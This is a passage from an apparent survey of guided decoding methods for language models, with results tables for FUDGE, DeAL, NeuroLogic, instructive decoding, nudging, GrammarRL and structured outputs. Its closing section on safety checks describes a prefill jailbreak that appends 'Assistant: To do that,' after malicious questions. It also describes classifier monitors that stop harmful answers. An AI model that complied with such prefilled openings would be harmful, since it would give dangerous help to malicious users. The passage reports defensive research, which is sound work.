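| Relevance | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Richness of content | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Correct grammar | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The hybrid lost more on every scale than the two methods' separate losses combined, and nearly three times that sum on grammar. The guidance may have been too strong for the fine-tuned model, because the researchers tuned its strength on the original Llama. The hybrid's slow speed suggests that the fine-tuned model spread its probability over more tokens. More implausible words would then pass the decoder's minimum probability of 0.001, and at that strength the discriminators can easily select one of them. Running the hybrid with weaker guidance would test this.

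Fine-tuning and FUDGE can work well together, but steering towards the wrong target can make the output worse. *Commonsense-Aware Prompting for Controllable Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Liu and Kilicoglu, 2022) used FUDGE to steer a fine-tuned BART model towards a conversational strategy such as reassurance or self-disclosure. With the strategy that a human supporter had actually used, FUDGE raised the overlap with the human's reply from 18.3 to 21.2 out of 100. When the strategy came from a classifier that was right only 16% of the time, FUDGE lowered the overlap from 15.7 to 14.3.

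### Guided decoding with and without an instruction

Ashok and Póczos found that prompting outperformed guided decoding, apparently because their guided models received no instruction. Two other studies tested an instruction alone, guided decoding alone, and both together.

The decoder in *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) looks ahead, as NeuroLogic A\*esque does, by generating trial continuations of up to 32 tokens, which a program or classifier scores. In one task, two models had to summarise each of 176 news articles in at most ten words, and human annotators judged whether the summaries were faithful.

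| Model | Method | Within ten words (%) | Faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Instruction | 16 | 79 |
| Falcon 7B | Guidance | 44 | 48 |
| Falcon 7B | Both | 73 | 72 |
| MPT 7B | Instruction | 3 | 86 |
| MPT 7B | Guidance | 53 | 79 |
| MPT 7B | Both | 53 | 86 |

For Falcon, the instruction greatly improved compliance and prevented most of the accuracy loss that guidance caused. For MPT, it made the guided summaries more faithful but no more likely to be short. Huang and colleagues explain that without the instruction, these models tend to write long summaries, so the five tokens the decoder considers at each step seldom lead to a good short one, whereas the instruction puts better options among those five.

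They also added guidance to an instruction that asked for a sentence with three to five given words. The share of sentences with all the words rose from 71% to 85% for MPT, from 62% to 80% for Falcon and from 30% to 51% for Dolly, a smaller model. Dolly gained the most points, but guidance removed only 30% of its failures, compared with nearly half for the other two. Guidance takes a lot of compute, since checking ten candidates can take 320 trial tokens for every token in the sentence.

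Mousavi and Termehchy (2024), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Controlled Prompting and Decoding*, gave Llama 2 the same kind of task with two prompt wordings. The plain one asked for a sentence using all the words "or inflections" of them, and the other spelled out the logic, as in "(dog or dogs) and (run or running)". They combined each wording with the original NeuroLogic decoder, which rewards required words, and with a form of SMC that forces the words in. Quality here means overlap with sentences written by people, scored out of 100.

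| Method | All words used (%) | Quality | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 18.8 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Logical instruction | 11.1 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| NeuroLogic alone | 0 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| NeuroLogic and plain instruction | 83.4 | 36.5 | 5.3 |
| NeuroLogic and logical instruction | 1.0 | 15.4 | 7.5 |
| SMC alone | 100 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| SMC and plain instruction | 100 | 25.9 | 25.3 |

The plain instruction and NeuroLogic each worked poorly alone but well together. With the logical wording, however, adding NeuroLogic reduced compliance. A developer who combines methods therefore has to retest the prompt's wording with the decoder on.

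NeuroLogic scored zero without an instruction, but this probably exaggerates how much it needs one. Its developers had used it to make GPT-2 include nearly all the required words without training the model for the task, so the settings or the software may have contributed to the zero score. SMC complied without an instruction, but its sentences were better with one.

### Contrasting two prompts

A decoder can also strengthen an instruction without a discriminator, by comparing the model's predictions under two prompts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, run the model once with the real instruction and once with a deliberately bad one. The new score of token v is

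p(v | real instruction) / p(v | bad instruction)^ε,

where ε is usually 0.3. The bad instruction can be random words, nothing at all, or an order to do the opposite of what the user asks. As in DExperts, the division favours tokens that the good version predicts more strongly than the bad one, but here a single model plays both parts.

Suppose the model gives "enjoy" a probability of 0.50 with the instruction and 0.10 without it, and the other two words have the probabilities used earlier. The formula raises "enjoy" to 0.61, lowers "usually" from 0.30 to 0.24 and lowers "like" from 0.20 to 0.15. Bayes' rule justifies the method when the bad version has no instruction. The ratio p(v | instruction) / p(v | no instruction) measures how strongly v is evidence that the instruction was there, so the model serves as its own discriminator.

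On 119 unfamiliar tasks, the bad instruction that worked best was to do the opposite. It raised the average overlap with reference answers by 1.1 to 1.4 points out of 100 in the four main models. Alpaca, which had not been trained on tasks from that collection, gained much more, rising from 23.6 to 31.4.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the prompt also contained two worked examples. Alpaca's gain fell from 7.8 points to 0.7, and gains in two of the main models fell to about half a point. The examples apparently fixed much of what the contrast would have fixed, an overlap that the grammar study couldn't measure. The method also runs the model twice for every token.

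### A small trained model guiding a large one

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of compute, but a small fine-tuned model can give it some of the same behaviour during decoding. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a large model that has had no instruction training. Whenever the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, a small chat model supplies the next word, and the large model then continues.

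The method relies on the finding that large models before and after instruction training mostly disagree where the base model is unsure. The base model's confidence fell below a threshold of 0.5 at only 11% of positions in the text, but these included over 80% of the places where training had substantially changed the prediction. Many of these changes involve style or structure, such as starting with "Sure" or setting out the reasoning step by step.

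They tested three families of models on 11 sets of questions, covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The figures are average scores.

| Family | Large, untrained (%) | Small chat model (%) | The two combined (%) | Large chat model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

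The combination beat both of its parts in every model family and came close to or slightly passed the large chat model. The two models have largely different weaknesses. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, the large Gemma model scored 6.7% and the small one 4.7%, but together they scored 86.0%. The large model could presumably solve the puzzle but seldom gave a usable answer by itself.

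The small model supplies about 10% of the tokens, and with caching the whole system takes about 15% longer than the large model alone. These tests measure correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints such as an exact length. The tests also used models that are now far weaker than the best ones.

### Training on guided output

Guided decoding can produce the texts that a model trains on. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with hard masks, which keep the output valid but can lead the model into poor answers. A Llama model writes several answers to each input with the mask on. An unchanged copy of the model then scores each answer by how probable it is given the input and how well the copy could reconstruct the input from it. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more probable, so the method needs no human-labelled data.

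The mask still applies after training, so the output is as valid as before and any improvement is in its content. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points with greedy decoding across three tasks and three model sizes.

The experiment also included beam search, which keeps several drafts, so it shows whether better search and training fix the same mistakes. These are the scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B:

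| Task | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam | Trained, greedy | Trained, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into written labels for signs | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| Classifying scientific papers | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| Finding names in text | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 80.1 |

Beam search helped the untrained model on every task. It helped much less after training, and made the sign-language translations slightly worse. Training seems to have taught the model to choose openings that search would otherwise have had to find. On the third task, however, beam search without training gave the best result, better than the two combined.

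Training is worthwhile if the developer will use the same format many times, because each answer then takes no more computation than ordinary masked decoding, but a new grammar requires training again.

### Training a model to fit the mask

Training and a hard mask can complement each other. Training makes valid output more probable, so the mask intervenes less often and distorts the model's probabilities less, while the mask prevents the failures that remain after training.

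OpenAI combined the methods in August 2024 to produce JSON that follows a developer's schema, which specifies which fields must appear and what each may contain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, its older model GPT-4 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time, while a new version of GPT-4o with the full system matched them 100%. Newtuple, a software company, reports in *OpenAI Structured Outputs* that the new model matched them 93% of the time without the mask. At that rate, the mask has to supply at least 0.07 nats, compared with at least 0.92 for a model that complies 40% of the time.

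Training on schemas may not account for the whole rise from 40% to 93%, because the two models differed in other ways too. Even a record that matches its schema can contain a wrong date.

A mask is still useful in 2026, at least for the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, which produced a valid format far more often with one. But GPT-5.4 nano's results collapsed on XML in the same tests, which suggests that a mask can do great harm when it enforces a format that the model was rarely trained on.

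### A second check on a safety-trained model

Developers add checks to trained models most often for safety, since no training makes harmful answers impossible. Huang and colleagues tested this approach with Dolly and a small reward model trained on people's judgements of how helpful and harmless answers were. They used the reward model to train Dolly by reinforcement learning, to guide its decoding, or both.

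| Method | Harmless answers to malicious questions (%) | Helpful answers to ordinary requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33 | 43 |
| Training | 80 | 70 |
| Guided decoding | 83 | 53 |
| Both | 93 | 70 |

Unlike the grammar hybrid, this combination improved one measure without worsening the other. The reward model scored Dolly's own answers during training, so Dolly did not have to imitate dialogues from another source, which may be why the two methods worked better together. The evidence is thin, though, as all these percentages are consistent with tests of 30 questions, in which case the combination beat training alone by four questions.

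A second safeguard helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. In another test, Huang and colleagues added the words "Assistant: To do that," after each malicious question, so that the model would continue as if it had already agreed to help. With a safety instruction in the prompt, 20% of answers were harmless, compared with 17% without one. With guided decoding, 73% were harmless, because the decoder scored the answer itself, regardless of how it began.

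Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) apply a similar check to a commercial model that already has safety training. One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates at every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. This second classifier is a future discriminator, but the system uses it to stop the answer when the estimate is too high, instead of reweighting tokens or inserting a warning as SafeNudge does. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

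Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) cut the computation needed for the check to about a fortieth of what a large classifier would use to read every exchange. A small probe first screens each exchange by reading the model's internal activations, and only suspicious ones go on to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic.
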